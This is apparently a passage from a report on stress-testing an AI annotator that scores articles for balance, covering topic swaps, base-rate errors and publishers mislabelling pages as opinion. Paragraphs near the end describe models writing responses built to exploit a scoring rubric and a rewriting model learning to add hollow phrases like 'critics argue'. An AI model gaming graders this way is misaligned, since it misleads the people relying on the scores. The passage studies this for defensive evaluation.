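| Test | What changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the topic | An article gives equal space to both sides, first on whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs and then on whether the MMR vaccine causes autism | Falls from 4.0 to 1.0 |
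| Reverse the side | The op-ed argues against a carbon tax instead of for one, with equally good arguments | Stays at 3.0 |
| Remove the genre label | The word "Opinion" disappears from the op-ed | Stays at 3.0 if the opening states the writer's position; otherwise only disclosure falls |
| Change the date | A balanced story on the cause of global warming moves from 1990 to 2021 | Falls from 4.0 to 1.0 |

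If the score doesn't change when the topic does, the annotator is judging form alone. The developer should also run the test on one-sided articles, where the vaccine version should score higher than the minimum wage version.

A developer can test an annotator for political bias by reversing the side an op-ed takes. *Poli-Bias* (2026) describes a similar method, in which researchers gave chatbots the same scenario twice with two countries swapped, and an AI judge looked for differences between the answers. To check the judge, they had a second model score everything again, hid the countries' names, and compared the judge's verdicts with people's. The second model reached the same main conclusions, and hiding the names made little difference. An annotator of op-eds needs the same checks, but nobody can hide which side an op-ed is on, so the developer has to rely on the reversed pairs for that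 check.

A judge that easily separates left from right can still misplace the centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three AI judges a left-leaning text, a right-leaning one and a balanced one. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, the average scores were 50, −62 and 16, so the balanced text came out as mildly left-leaning. Three texts were too few to tell whether the judges were biased or the balanced text wasn't quite balanced. A fairness test has the same ambiguity, since two opposite op-eds are never equally good. The developer should therefore test many pairs on many questions and look at the average difference between the sides.

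Removing the op-ed's label should not change its genre, because the annotator identifies genre from what the document does. If the op-ed doesn't reveal its position until late in the text, the disclosure score should fall to 2 and the final score to 2.7. If the omission score also falls, the annotator has probably started treating the op-ed as a news report.

For the date test, the developer has to remove clues such as references to later events. The developer should also test the story with no date. If the annotator then marks the claim as unclear, proportion no longer applies and the story scores 4.0, whichever year it comes from. This is a weakness of the rubric, and the simplest remedy is to flag every score that depends on an unclear claim.

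### What do mistakes about settled claims cost?

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 one-sided informational documents, such as explainers and reference pages. Their genre doesn't excuse one-sidedness, so each should get a high score only if its claim is settled. Of these documents, 200 concern settled claims and take the side that the evidence supports, and the other 800 concern open questions. A classifier that sorts each kind correctly 90% of the time would produce these results.

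| | Excused | Marked down |
|---|---|---|
| 200 documents on settled claims | 180 | 20 |
| 800 documents on open questions | 80 | 720 |

The classifier excuses 260 documents, and 80 of them, or 31%, should not have been excused. This share is much higher than the 10% error rate because open questions are four times as common as settled claims here, so even a small fraction of them is a lot of documents. With 800 documents on settled claims and 200 on open questions, only 20 of the 740 excused documents would be mistakes, or about 3%.

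To bring the wrongly excused share down to 10% in the original example, the classifier would have to label 97.5% of the documents on open questions correctly. Adding an "unclear" label may be easier. Suppose the classifier applied it to 60 of the 80 documents it would have wrongly excused and 40 of the 180 it would have rightly excused. It would then excuse 160 documents, 20 of them (12.5%) wrongly. A larger model with a search tool could check the 100 unclear ones.

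Mistakes also do more harm when they repeat on the same claim than when they are scattered. Wrongly excusing 80 one-sided documents on 80 different questions would do little harm, and other documents in the collection would oppose many of them. But an annotator that wrongly treats a claim as settled will repeat the mistake every time the claim comes up. If it treats it as settled that raising the minimum wage never causes job losses, it will excuse one-sided pages that support the claim, mark down one-sided pages that oppose it, and treat balanced articles as false balance. A filter would then remove the last two kinds of document and leave the collection more one-sided than before. So a developer should count errors by claim as well as by document, and have people check the claims that affect the most documents.

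The 20 explainers that the classifier wrongly marks down are fewer, but losing them may be worse. They are accurate documents on settled claims, and removing them makes falsely balanced documents a larger share of the training data on those subjects.

### Can a publisher call everything an op-ed?

The rubric lets op-eds leave out more than news reports or explainers, so a publisher might label everything "Opinion". That wouldn't help much. Suppose the campaign page adds the label but keeps its title, "The facts", and its neutral tone. The annotator would still treat it as an informational page because readers would take it as one. Disclosure might rise to 2, the score for a label that conflicts with the rest of the page, and proportion might rise to 1. Omission would stay at 0, so the final score would be 1.0.

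If the organisation rewrote the page as open advocacy, it could reach 3.0, as long as leaving out the study didn't make its facts misleading. That is fair, because readers would know they were reading advocacy. To score higher, the page would have to give readers some idea of how well supported other views are.

The op-ed genre also doesn't excuse a false impression about a settled claim. A clearly labelled column that says the MMR vaccine causes autism, and never mentions that nearly all the evidence is against this, would score 0 on proportion and no more than 1.0 overall.

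Writers and publishers will find other tricks, and so will models. Roy and colleagues describe a way to look for them in advance. One model reads a criterion and writes responses designed to score well while violating its purpose. A second model scores them, and a third, which isn't given the scores, judges whether each high-scoring response is a cheat. Before any repairs, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 36.0% after the researchers added caps and clauses about what not to reward. Agreement among judges barely fell. The researchers also found that judges can agree closely on scores even when a rubric is easy to exploit.

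Most people who write web pages have never heard of these rubrics, so deliberate cheating may be rare in an ordinary collection. Cheating is a bigger risk if a developer has a model rewrite documents to improve their scores, because the model could learn to add phrases such as "critics argue" without any actual criticism to support them.

### Does a true conclusion excuse an unfair argument?

An annotator may score an article too generously because it correctly says the MMR vaccine is safe. For example, an article might correctly say that the vaccine doesn't cause autism but claim that parents who worry about it only want to win lawsuits. The timing of their children's first signs of autism misled many of those parents. The article replaces their reason with an invented motive, so it scores 0 on accuracy. It scores 4 on both proportion and omission, for an average of 2.7, but the cap lowers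 its final score to 1.0.

This rubric works only if the accuracy score never depends on whether a claim is settled. When a claim is settled, a writer may leave out the other side's case but may not misstate it. Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem in scoring AI reasoning, where a model can reach the right answer through faulty steps. Developers address this by scoring the steps as well as the answer.

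The annotator may still raise the accuracy score because it agrees with the conclusion. To test for this, a developer can write two articles with the same true conclusion, one that describes the parents' reasoning correctly and one that invents a motive. The second should score much lower, and if the scores are about the same, the annotator is rewarding the conclusion.

Writers can also present an open claim as if it followed from a true one. An editorial might show that humans are warming the planet and then say that nobody who accepts the science could oppose a carbon tax. The first claim would score 4 on proportion, but the second would score 0 because it treats an open question as settled. Because the lowest score counts, the editorial's final score can't be above 1.0.
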